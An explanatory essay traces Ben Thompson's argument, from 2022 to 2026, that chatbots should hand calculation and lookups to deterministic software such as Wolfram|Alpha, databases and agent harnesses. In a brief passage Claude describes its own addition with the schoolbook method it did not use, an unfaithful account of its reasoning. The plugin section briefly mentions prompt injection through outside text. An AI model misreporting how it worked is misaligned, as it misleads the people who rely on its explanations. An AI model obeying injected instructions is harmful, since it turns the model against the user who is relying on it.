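# Ben Thompson's case for giving language models deterministic tools, from ChatGPT plugins to agents

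## The calculator and the chatbot: the distinction Thompson drew in 2022

Ben Thompson is an American business analyst who has written Stratechery, a newsletter on the strategy of technology and media companies, since 2013. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he argued there that ordinary computers work out answers by fixed rules, while chatbots produce answers that are likely given the text they learned from. He returned to the argument in March 2023, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the calculation service Wolfram|Alpha, and again in later years as companies built agents that check their own work. The argument supports letting a language model hand some questions to conventional software instead of answering everything itself.

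### How each machine reaches an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short strings of digits. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

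OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains where the probabilities come from and why they mislead. In the main phase of training, the model learns from a huge amount of fluent text that isn't labeled true or false. Spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, so larger models stop making mistakes there. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model may produce a date that sounds right even if the real one hardly appeared in its training text. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot about Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the paper, the chatbot gave three different titles for his doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. ChatGPT also went through a second round of training, which used people's ratings to make the better-rated kinds of answers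 more probable but added no step that looks up whether an answer is true.

A calculator follows a procedure its designers set in advance, without using probabilities, so it can do a sum that has never appeared in print. Schoolbook addition illustrates the idea. To add 4,839 and 3,948, you start on the right, where 9 and 8 make 17, so you write 7 and carry 1. Next, 3, 4 and the carried 1 make 8. Then 8 and 9 make 17, so you write 7 and carry 1 again, and 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8. The total is 8,787, and subtracting 45 leaves 8,742.

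Thompson calls the calculator deterministic, which by the standard definition means that the same input always gives the same output. He calls the chatbot probabilistic. Its output comes from learned likelihoods, so it may well be right, but no rule guarantees that it is.

### Hobbes, a sum and ten prime numbers

*AI Homework*, published on Stratechery in December 2022, opens with a school assignment for which Thompson's daughter had to play Thomas Hobbes as a defense witness in a classroom trial of Napoleon. Thompson put a question for her to ChatGPT a few hours after its release. It replied confidently, with supporting evidence and a citation to Hobbes, but got his philosophy backwards. Hobbes held that only an absolute monarch could keep people out of the anarchy of their natural state, while his younger contemporary John Locke argued for dividing power. Thompson guessed that the mistake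 arose because essays on the internet nearly always discuss the two men together, so Locke's ideas appear close to Hobbes's name in the training text.

If he was right, this is a different failure from the birthdays. Hobbes's absolutism is standard textbook material, and ChatGPT still got it wrong. Thompson's explanation was that ChatGPT "doesn't have any internal record of right and wrong", which is a little too strong for later models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's model Claude that makes it decline to answer by default and switches off when a familiar name comes up. Claude therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about an unknown Michael Batkin. But a name can be familiar when the facts attached to it are wrong or missing, so a signal that tracks familiarity would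 have been little help with Hobbes.

Thompson compared ChatGPT with the pocket calculator, the obvious precedent for a machine that does homework, to show how the two differ. Teachers had coped with calculators by asking pupils to show their work, since there is one path to the right answer and following it is the point of the exercise. A calculator returns 8,742 for 4,839 + 3,948 - 45 every time, but ChatGPT got it wrong. Thompson admitted that he had to work a little to make it fail, and added that GPT-3, the older OpenAI model it was built on, got three-digit addition wrong most of the time.

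That last remark depends on how the model is prompted, whereas a calculator's accuracy does not depend on seeing examples first. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the model solved 34.2 percent of three-digit additions and 4 percent of four-digit ones when it was given only the question. OpenAI's own paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 80.2 percent and about 25 percent when solved examples came before the question.

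The same OpenAI paper complicates Thompson's description of ChatGPT as "a pattern matcher". The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. For subtraction, they found 2 out of 2,000. So GPT-3 had mostly not memorized the answers, and its mistakes often looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1. Anthropic later traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is not the method it used. "Pattern matcher" undersells the way of adding that training produced, but Thompson's larger point stands, because nobody designed that method or showed that it always works.

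ChatGPT got the prime numbers right, and Thompson found this more interesting than the failures. He quoted a post on engraved.blog in which Jonas Degrave told ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, replying to each command with what the screen would show. Degrave created a file, read it back, and then entered a short Python program to find the first ten primes. ChatGPT returned the correct list in about 10 seconds, while his own machine took 30 to run the same program.

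ChatGPT was quicker because it didn't run any Python. It produced the text that most plausibly follows such a command, and because so many pages list the first ten primes, that text was also correct. Thompson then asked for the ten primes directly, got them, and wrote that they were "simply known". Degrave's terminal was just as fluent when there were no facts to reproduce. It browsed websites on an internet that did not exist, and by the end, as the programmer Simon Willison (2022) noted, Degrave had it hallucinating replies from imagined versions of itself.

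### The human editor

In December 2022, Thompson's remedy for ChatGPT's errors was to have a person review its output. He cited Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as a recent example of what happens without that review. The site had just banned answers from ChatGPT. Its moderators explained that the answers were often wrong, usually looked good and took no effort to produce, so thousands of them had swamped the volunteers who check quality. Thompson adopted a method called the sandwich from *Generative AI*, a joint post by the blogger Noah Smith and the pseudonymous AI researcher roon. A human gives the prompt, the AI offers options, and the human chooses one and edits it.

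Thompson imagined schools supplying an AI system that pupils would have to use. It would record every answer and sometimes give wrong ones on purpose, and the pupils' homework would be to catch the wrong answers. According to the summary of the article in Stratechery (2022), the real training for everyone "will be in verifying and editing information".

This asks a lot of the verifier. Thompson caught the Hobbes error because he already knew what Hobbes thought, which a pupil new to Hobbes would not. Stack Overflow's moderators had made the same complaint about code, where spotting a bad answer often took a detailed read by someone with expertise. But anyone can check the sum in seconds on a calculator. *AI Homework* treats catching the two errors as one skill, "whether that be with basic math or with basic political theory". It does not yet suggest that the chatbot could use the calculator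 itself.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Thompson's example of a deterministic device is the calculator, which gives the same answer every time and is also correct. A device can have either of these properties without the other.

A setting called temperature controls how likely a chatbot is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992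 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chip adds. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model picks. The lab rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS soon added the method to SGLang, another program for running models, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

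Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true. The repair determined which one appears without affecting the truth of either. If a model has not learned the title of Kalai's dissertation, a repaired server at temperature zero will probably return the same wrong title every time. That may even be worse for the user, because three conflicting answers at least show that something is wrong.

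The Pentium, a processor Intel released in 1993, is the opposite case, because it followed its rules and got the answer wrong. As Ken Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the chip divided quickly by looking up each digit of the result in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. The method tolerates a digit that is slightly off, since a later negative digit can correct the total, but it cannot recover from a 0 in place of a 2. In October 1994, a number theorist named Nicely, who was studying primes, noticed that 1/824633702441 came out wrong on three different Pentiums and right on his older computers. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests and thought it trivial, because only about one value in 9 billion triggered it. It eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million. Intel blamed the gaps in the table on an error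 in a script, but Shirriff, who read the table off the silicon under a microscope, concluded that the mathematics defining the table was wrong.

### Answers from a rule and answers from likelihood

Thompson used "deterministic" to describe both whether an answer is repeatable and where it comes from, and the second matters more. The rules of division determine what 1/824633702441 should be, so a wrong result from a chip is a defect that someone can locate and repair. Once Intel corrected the table, the new chips no longer made that error in any division. A language model's answer comes from what training made likely. It can be right every time anyone checks, as with the first ten primes, but when the model is wrong about Hobbes, there is no table of philosophers with a faulty entry to correct. The model's reliability can also vary with features of the question that shouldn't matter.

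Long addition is a clean test of this because the rule is the same for five digits as for fifty. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from one digit to 100 and asked for just the sum. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and at 20 digits most of the models already had a noticeable error rate. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three before the model processes them, a grouping that has no role in the rules of arithmetic.

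Many of the other errors were in columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a model carried a 1 it should not have or failed to carry one. For several models, these errors looked roughly independent. If the probability of an error in each such column is *p*, the model's chance of getting a sum with *n* of these columns right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, so at an illustrative error rate of 2 percent per column, the model would get about 74 percent of these sums right.

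Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with permission to run code, did far better than the other systems in the test. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. Bie and colleagues still recorded some errors when the model had not used the script or had miscopied its result.

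## The Wolfram|Alpha plugin: "ChatGPT Gets a Computer", March 2023

On March 23, 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, outside services that ChatGPT could call while writing an answer. One of the first connected it to Wolfram|Alpha, a website that takes questions in ordinary English and computes the answers from formulas and curated data. The following week, Thompson published *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* on Stratechery. The title reflects his argument that the plugin gave ChatGPT the use of a machine that could already do arithmetic, rather than improving ChatGPT's own arithmetic.

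### Prediction in brains and chatbots

Thompson began with a common argument skeptics use to dismiss ChatGPT, that it isn't thinking because it predicts words. Mike Conover had shown it the first four paragraphs of a recent Stratechery article, asked who wrote them, and then asked it to explain its reasoning. Thompson pointed out that the software sent the model the whole conversation along with the new question, and the model predicted a suitable reply word by word. The explanation therefore did not report any earlier reasoning.

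Thompson answered the skeptics with the ideas of Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring and also developed a theory of the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, Hawkins argued that a computer needs a programmer and has to be perfect to work at all, while a brain teaches itself and tolerates failures. In a later book, *A Thousand Brains*, he proposed that the brain constantly predicts what its inputs will be. A correct prediction means the brain's model of the world is accurate, and when a prediction fails, the brain attends to the error and updates the model. If Hawkins is right, the skeptics' description of ChatGPT also roughly describes intelligence. Thompson added that the theory is not accepted fact, and that it isn't clear how an experiment could prove it.

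Hawkins's theory also allows for false beliefs. After an amputation, the part of the brain that modeled the limb keeps modeling it, so people can feel an itch in an arm that is gone. Thompson compared this to a chatbot's hallucinations. The comparison works better for the error than for its correction, because a phantom limb typically fades over some months as the brain adjusts its model, while ChatGPT's training was over before the conversation began. A user who corrected ChatGPT added text to that conversation but did not change the model.

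Thompson did not think hallucination was always a fault. Six weeks earlier he had a long conversation with Sydney, a persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he still called the most remarkable computing experience of his life. He wrote that making things up is bad in a search engine but is also "creation", and that a chatbot that does it can communicate emotions as well as facts. The problem he had started with in December remained, and he asked, "Sydney was interesting, but what about homework?"

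### From Boole's algebra to a computer for ChatGPT

Thompson used the history in Chris Dixon's 2017 article *How Aristotle Created the Computer* to explain why ordinary computers are good at homework. In the nineteenth century, George Boole turned Aristotle's logic into algebra. "All men are mortal" became *x* = *x* × *y*, where *x* is the set of men, *y* is the set of mortal things, and multiplying two sets gives the things that belong to both. The equation holds when the set of mortal men is the same as the set of all men. Anyone can work with it by following the rules of the algebra, without knowing anything about men or mortality.

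Claude Shannon later saw that electrical switches obey the same algebra. Two switches, one after the other, pass a current only if both are closed, which is the logical "and". Shannon used such switches to design a circuit that adds two binary digits. In binary, 1 plus 1 is 10, so the circuit writes 0 and carries 1. The carry is the logical "and" of the two digits, because it is 1 only when both are 1. A chain of these adders can add longer numbers column by column, as taught in school, and modern processors still contain them.

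Thompson concluded that computers do exactly what they are told, and that a bug is a programmer telling the computer to do the wrong thing. A chatbot runs on the same kind of circuits, but no programmer wrote the rules for its answers. They emerged from training, and Sydney "was not at all what Microsoft intended". This is how a program running on some of the world's fastest chips could be bad at sums. The chips did exact arithmetic, but they used it to calculate the probability of the next token, and the user's sum was processed as text like any other.

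Thompson then showed three questions that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had got wrong and that ChatGPT answered correctly with the plugin. In the log for one of them, about the planet Mercury, ChatGPT went through several exchanges with Wolfram|Alpha before settling on a request. Thompson admitted that he would have struggled with the questions too, since "that's what computers are for!" He concluded that ChatGPT now had a computer of its own.

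The three correct answers are a demonstration that favors Wolfram|Alpha, because all three questions came from its creator, Stephen Wolfram, who had picked his examples to show where it could help.

### Wolfram's case for joining the two methods

Wolfram had proposed the connection on January 9, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (2023). He listed questions that ChatGPT had answered fluently but wrongly. It gave the wrong distance from Chicago to Tokyo and the wrong value for 3 to the power 73, a 35-digit number. It also got the integral of *x*² cos(2*x*) wrong, and when he asked for its steps, it made the sort of mistakes a confused student makes. Asked about livestock in Turkey, it made up figures and cited a relevant source for them.

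These errors have different causes. A model could repeat the distance from Chicago to Tokyo if it had seen it during training, but seeing the distances between many other cities wouldn't be enough to get it right. Calculating an unseen distance reliably requires both cities' coordinates and a formula for the shortest path over a globe. The number of sheep in Turkey, however, has to come from a count that someone has entered in a database. Wolfram|Alpha offered both computation and curated data, and Wolfram's argument for it is much stronger for computation.

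His general argument was that machine learning may get something right 95 percent of the time (an illustrative figure) but be unable to get the last 5 percent right. Often 95 percent is enough, because the task has no single right answer or because a person will choose among the results. For "things that have to be perfect", he thought machine learning was the wrong method, and he said the same of humans. He did not expect bigger networks to change this, because some computations have no shortcut, and the only way to learn the result is to run every step. He calls this property computational irreducibility. It limits what a network can guess in one go, but it applies less to a model that works through the steps one at a time, and the argument does not establish which everyday questions are irreducible.

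Wolfram also combined the two systems by hand. He had ChatGPT list the facts in its livestock answer that needed checking, ran them through Wolfram|Alpha, and pasted the results back into the chat. ChatGPT then used them to rewrite its answer. This worked because both systems accept ordinary English. ChatGPT did not have to write precise code, since Wolfram|Alpha could convert a loosely worded request into code.

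When the plugin came out in March, Wolfram (2023) presented it in *ChatGPT Gets Its "Wolfram Superpowers"!* as bringing together two AI traditions that had developed mostly apart for over half a century. The statistical tradition, which includes neural networks, learns patterns from examples. The symbolic tradition applies explicit rules to formal expressions and goes back to the mathematical logic in Thompson's history. Thompson quoted Wolfram's claim from January that together they could be "much stronger than either could ever achieve on their own".

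### What happened during a plugin call

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes the two documents that a plugin began with, a manifest and a specification. The manifest gave the plugin's name and purpose in one version for people and another for the model. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list plugin, the description for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The specification listed the requests that the service would accept.

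The user then switched on up to three plugins at a time. According to the OpenAI documentation quoted in *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, OpenAI put a short description of each one in a message sent to the model but hidden from the user. The model therefore received each plugin as extra text at the top of the conversation.

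If a user asked how far Tokyo is from Chicago and the plugin's description made it look relevant, the model could write a request to the plugin instead of an ordinary reply. OpenAI noted that a language model can only emit text, so other software had to send the request. Wolfram's plugin accepted requests in plain English, which Wolfram|Alpha translated into the company's programming language, Wolfram Language. It also accepted code in that language, which could do more but had to be exactly right. If the code produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again.

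Wolfram|Alpha calculated the distance and returned it as text, which was added to the model's prompt before the model wrote its answer. The user could see the query and the result in a box marked "Used Wolfram".

The plugin calculated by fixed rules, but the model still wrote the request and the final answer by prediction. Wolfram described several ways this could go wrong. Given a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but did not call the plugin until he typed "Use Wolfram". A question about the size of Mercury first returned a result for the wrong Mercury. ChatGPT sometimes wrote code with functions that don't exist. When a result contained more than the answer needed, the model selected a few pieces and could choose the wrong ones. OpenAI's testers found that attackers could also exploit the model through prompt injection, which places instructions to the model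 in text from outside.

Wolfram advised users to "always check what ChatGPT actually sent to the Wolfram plugin", and what came back. A user who does this is acting as Thompson's human editor, but the job is easier, because someone who doesn't know how far Tokyo is from Chicago can still see whether the query named the right two cities.

### Was the Tesla hallucination "now moot"?

Thompson's boldest claim for the plugin was that an example in Wikipedia's article on AI hallucination was "now moot". In the example, a chatbot that doesn't know Tesla's revenue picks a plausible figure, such as $13.6 billion, and keeps insisting on it. Thompson's reason was that ChatGPT could now look the revenue up in Wolfram|Alpha. He also noted that "for some reason Wolfram|Alpha's data is behind", although the stock price was correct.

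The plugin stopped ChatGPT from inventing a revenue figure for Tesla, but it did not ensure that the user got the latest one. Revenue, like the number of sheep in Turkey, can't be calculated from a rule, and a database will keep returning last year's figure until somebody updates it. An old figure is accurate if the answer includes its date, but ChatGPT wrote the answer and could still make it false by presenting the figure as current.

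The lookup was still an improvement because a reader could open the box, see that the figure came from Wolfram|Alpha and check its date, and Wolfram's staff could correct an error for everyone. An invented figure like $13.6 billion has no source to check. But the lookup happened only if the user had switched on the plugin and the model called it, so "moot" was too strong even for Tesla.

### A test with 105 problems

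That summer, computer scientists Ernest Davis of New York University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin tested the combination on problems that Wolfram had not chosen. Aaronson was then on leave at OpenAI. For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023), they wrote 105 original math and science questions at high school and college level. They ran each question with the Wolfram plugin and again with Code Interpreter, OpenAI's own plugin, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. They finished writing the questions before testing began and started a fresh chat for nearly every one.

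The questions came in three sets. Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary" numerical problems that were deliberately tedious, such as finding the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. He also wrote 53 problems that require some knowledge and a mental picture but no calculation. Aaronson wrote 20 "motivated" problems that people might enjoy arguing about.

| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | Random guessing |
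|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | not given |
| Calculation-free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | not given |

Both combinations did best when a single formula gave the answer. One of Aaronson's problems was to find the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of 0s and 1s is invertible, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The matrix is invertible only if no row is a combination of the rows before it, so the probability is the product of (1 − 2⁻ʲ) for *j* from 1 to 100, or about 0.289. Both combinations got this right, though many good students would not.

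The failures often occurred in the exchange between GPT-4 and Wolfram Alpha. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped without an answer, even though it can give the date without the plugin. In another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in meters, but GPT-4 failed to convert it to astronomical units in eight calls. Wolfram Alpha also returned a probability as an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate its size and did not request a decimal.

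At other times GPT-4 did not use the tool when it should have. A problem about two bank accounts needed a short loop to add the interest year by year. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 ran the loop and got the answer, but with Code Interpreter it worked through the loop itself and got it wrong, at one point treating $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26. GPT-4 also made a useless call, sending Wolfram Alpha the formula for force, F = ma, and receiving "a m" in return.

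A calculator could not have helped with some of the rest. One problem was whether Joe and Beth could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan but 100 miles from each other. Both combinations answered no, as if the lake were a single point. GPT-4 called Code Interpreter only three times on the 53 calculation-free problems, so that score mostly reflects the model by itself.

Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plugin made GPT-4 much stronger, but said they had no experimental evidence for this because they had run few of the problems on GPT-4 alone. They also cited a larger test, SciBench, in which Wang and colleagues found that prompting a model to write Wolfram code lowered its scores. SciBench used its own prompts instead of the plugin, which may explain the difference. Thompson's verdict that the combination "works so well" was fair for his three questions, but it failed about three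 times in four on the arbitrary problems, usually because GPT-4 had set the problem up wrongly.

A later test fits that diagnosis. In September 2024, with plugins gone, Davis gave the same questions to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024). By his count, it correctly answered 24 of the 32 arbitrary problems, 48 of the 53 calculation-free ones and 18 of Aaronson's 20. The questions had been online for a year, so the training data might have included them, though Davis doubted that this mattered much. Most of the remaining errors involved spatial visualization. But in one of Aaronson's problems, the model dropped a factor of π² partway through a long calculation, the kind of error Thompson wanted a computer to prevent.

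### The Aggregator argument and the end of plugins

The day after his essay, Thompson turned from how plugins affected accuracy to how they could help OpenAI's business. In *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, he argued that OpenAI had been a research company whose obvious product was its API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Then ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within weeks. Thompson saw plugins as a sign that OpenAI had accepted that it was now a consumer company.

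Thompson called ChatGPT an Aggregator, his term for a company that controls demand. An Aggregator builds a product that people choose for themselves. Its huge audience attracts suppliers, and their need for that audience gives the company power over them. Expedia, Kayak and Instacart had already built plugins, and Thompson imagined OpenAI auctioning the default place in each category, such as travel. He also asked why OpenAI should keep selling an API at all, when the API used scarce chips that ChatGPT needed.

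The argument assumed that people who came to ChatGPT would use other companies' services there, but they mostly didn't use them through plugins. By June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that they hadn't found a market that wanted them. Willison (2023) agreed in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, writing that he used web browsing and Code Interpreter every day but hadn't made a habit of using any other company's plugin. He quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website.

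In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up without writing code. Thompson looked back on plugins in *The OpenAI Keynote* and called the concept "incredibly elegant" but the user interface "terrible". Users had to get a plugin from the store, select it before starting a conversation, and then wait while ChatGPT communicated with the service. He thought ChatGPT should recognize a math question and call Wolfram|Alpha without being asked. He also wondered whether plugins and GPTs might both prove a dead end, because OpenAI had just shown Code Interpreter writing a program to split the cost of an Airbnb in Paris, and a model that can write its own tools may not need a store of them.

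Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that just before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers asking them to turn their work into GPTs. Many developers preferred plugins, which could do more. Gizmodo suggested that security was part of the reason, since researchers had warned that plugins could expose people's chat histories. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's own explanation, which was that GPTs now had "full feature parity" and improvements that plugin users had asked for. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024, and existing ones on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. Wolfram moved his service to a GPT. OpenAI has since reused the name for a different way of connecting tools to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, which it documents in *Plugins*.

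Thompson raised the subject with Altman in October 2025, in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. "ChatGPT plugins, that didn't work," Altman said, but he added that GPTs had found a surprising amount of use, often inside companies. He was trying again with apps that ran inside ChatGPT. Thompson said he had "probably" been wrong to complain about the API.

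## From company data to coding agents: how the argument returned, 2023 to 2026

Thompson's argument did not depend on ChatGPT's plugins, which lasted a year. In August 2023, while the plugins were still running, he applied it to companies that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about their own business. By 2026 he was applying it to agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps and call other software to do it. That software still supplies answers, but it also checks the model's work.

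### Company data and the source of truth

Thompson made the August 2023 argument in a short update for subscribers and quoted it in *MKBHDs For Everything* (Stratechery, April 2024). The update concerned a feature, then "coming soon", that would connect a chatbot to a company's existing applications. Thompson thought that if a company trained a model on its own records, they would be "simply a bit more text in a sea of it". He wanted the records to stay in ordinary software that the model could query, which would make the model "the interface to the source of truth".

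Suppose a manager asks for March sales in Ohio. A model trained on the company's invoices could produce a total that looks about right. A model with access to the sales database would turn the question into a query, and the database would add up the matching invoices. If a clerk entered another one this morning, the total would include it without anyone having to retrain the model.

Thompson wrote that such systems "deterministically give you the right answer". They do give the right answer to the query they receive, but the model may have chosen the wrong query. March sales could mean orders placed in March or payments received, with or without refunds, and the database will total any of these exactly. Thompson's advice also suits the things a company already counts much better than the knowledge it keeps in contracts, emails and meeting notes, which is often substantial. Software can find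 every email that mentions a lost customer, but it can't calculate why the customer left, so the model has to read the emails and infer the reason.

### How models came to call other software

In the same update, Thompson wrote that the specifics of product implementations were "not the point", and they soon changed. In June 2023, OpenAI had given developers a feature called function calling, which outlived plugins. It works much like a plugin call. The model requests a function by replying with its name and inputs in a fixed format. However, developers choose the functions and run them in their own code, so the user never visits a plugin store.

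Developers still had to write separate code to connect each AI application to each service, so five applications that each used 20 services would need 100 connections. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for these connections. With the protocol, developers adapt each application and each service once, so the same example would need 25 adaptations.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman called the past two years a "connector era". He complained that a connector reaches only what a program's makers have opened to other software, and many programs offer no such access. OpenAI's new model, Astra, could operate ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does, which he described as almost a universal connector. This greatly extends the range of conventional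 software a model can use, but a model that reads a total off a screen has more chances to misread it than one that receives the number in a fixed format.

### Write, run, read the error, try again

Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026) gives Thompson's fullest account of what tools do for an agent. He wrote it to explain why he no longer thought AI spending was a bubble, and in it he divided the history of language models into three stages.

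ChatGPT began the first stage in November 2022. It was useful but often wrong, so its users had to check what it wrote. The second stage began in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. Thompson explained that earlier models wrote one token after another and were stuck with an early guess, while o1 could check whether its answer was correct and try another. He dated the third stage to December 2025, when two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began completing tasks that took hours.

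Thompson attributed much of the third stage to the harness, "the software that actually controls the model". The harness runs the model, carries out its requests to use tools and returns the results. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a program to average a column of exam scores. The model writes one and the harness runs it, but the program stops with an error because one cell contains the word "absent". The harness adds the error message to the model's prompt. The model then writes a new version that skips any cell without a number, and the harness runs it successfully.

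Here the model produces the answer itself, rather than passing one on from Wolfram|Alpha as in the plugin essay, and the computer tests whether it works. Thompson had left that testing to a human editor in December 2022, but now he wrote that agents verify results "without humans needing to be in the loop".

The exam scores also show what such a check can miss. If the scores are 80, 60 and "absent", a program that skips the absent pupil gives an average of 70, while one that counts the absence as zero gives about 47. Both programs run without crashing, so only the teacher can decide how to count an absence.

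Thompson limited his claim to "verifiable use cases like coding". The economist Christian Catalini makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. Catalini argues that AI has made it much cheaper to generate things but not to verify them. He writes that the dividing line for automation used to be between routine and non-routine work, and is now increasingly between work that people can measure and work they can't.

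Thompson argued that the improvement in December came from changes to Claude Code's harness, because Anthropic had released the underlying model, Opus 4.5, on November 24 with little attention. He also concluded that if agents need a model and a harness built for each other, the companies that make both should earn more than those that sell a model anyone can swap out. The dates are weak evidence that the harness caused the improvement, because there would have been the same delay if users had needed a few weeks to find out what the new model could do.

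Brockman gave Thompson a reason to doubt that today's harnesses will keep their value. OpenAI had spent much of 2026 writing "skills", instructions that taught its models how the company liked things done, and several of them now made Astra perform worse. He recommended building "deterministic infrastructure" but warned that the scaffolding around a model can eventually hold it back, like training wheels. The skills are a poor test of Thompson's argument, though, because they are advice for the model to read. A harness that runs a program and reports a crash gives the model new information about that program. A better model may need less advice and still benefit from the crash report.

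### Thompson's own harness

Thompson returns to the distinction in *Write Things Down*, published on Stratechery in September 2026. He describes the harness as "deterministic software" and credits Claude Code's harness with giving a model a crude kind of memory. The agent writes notes to files and reads them later, although the model itself doesn't change after training. The files preserve the notes exactly, including any mistakes the model made when writing them.

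He had also built his own system, which began as a status board where an agent tracked his many software projects. He then made one for an assistant who looks after his house, and the assistant added a "tickler", a list of reminders that come up on future dates. When Thompson rebuilt the system to be more reliable, he had the tickler "written deterministically" and realized that he had basically written a harness. The tickler is a small but clear case for his argument, because a reminder set for Tuesday should appear on Tuesday without a model having to predict anything.

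Thompson made a home inventory app in June out of a similar instinct, though he didn't put it in those terms. Birchtree's *AI coding is creating a new generation of makers* quotes his complaint that other AI inventory apps "trust AI too much". They were supposed to identify everything in a photograph of a room, but got half of it wrong. Thompson's assistant went around the house and cataloged it.

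### How good the check has to be

Checking can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets a task right on 70 percent of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that a perfect check allows up to three tries. The probability that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so the agent succeeds on 97.3 percent of tasks.

Now suppose the check still passes every right attempt but also passes one wrong attempt in ten. Each try then has a 70 percent chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 3 percent chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. The other 27 percent of the time, the agent tries again. After three tries, it has delivered a right answer on 94 percent of tasks and a wrong one on 4 percent, and has given up on the remaining 2 percent. About 4 percent of accepted results are therefore wrong (0.03 ÷ 0.73), and allowing more tries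 would not reduce that share. The share is higher on harder tasks. If the model is right on only 30 percent of attempts, about 19 percent of the results accepted by the same check are wrong.

Real attempts are not independent. An error message can make the second attempt better than the first, and a model that misinterprets the request may repeat the mistake on every attempt.

Some checks are close to perfect. Brockman told Thompson that OpenAI had used its own model to improve the design of a chip called Jalapeño. A month before a deadline, the engineers could either study the model's changes or have it make more. They had it make more because they already knew that the changes were correct. OpenAI had deliberately written the design in a form that allows this kind of verification. Most software has only a set of tests, each of which tries the program on a particular case.

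*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. Coding agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, as often as they liked. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check grouping records and joining two tables, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required everything the hidden tests checked, so a correct program should have passed both sets.

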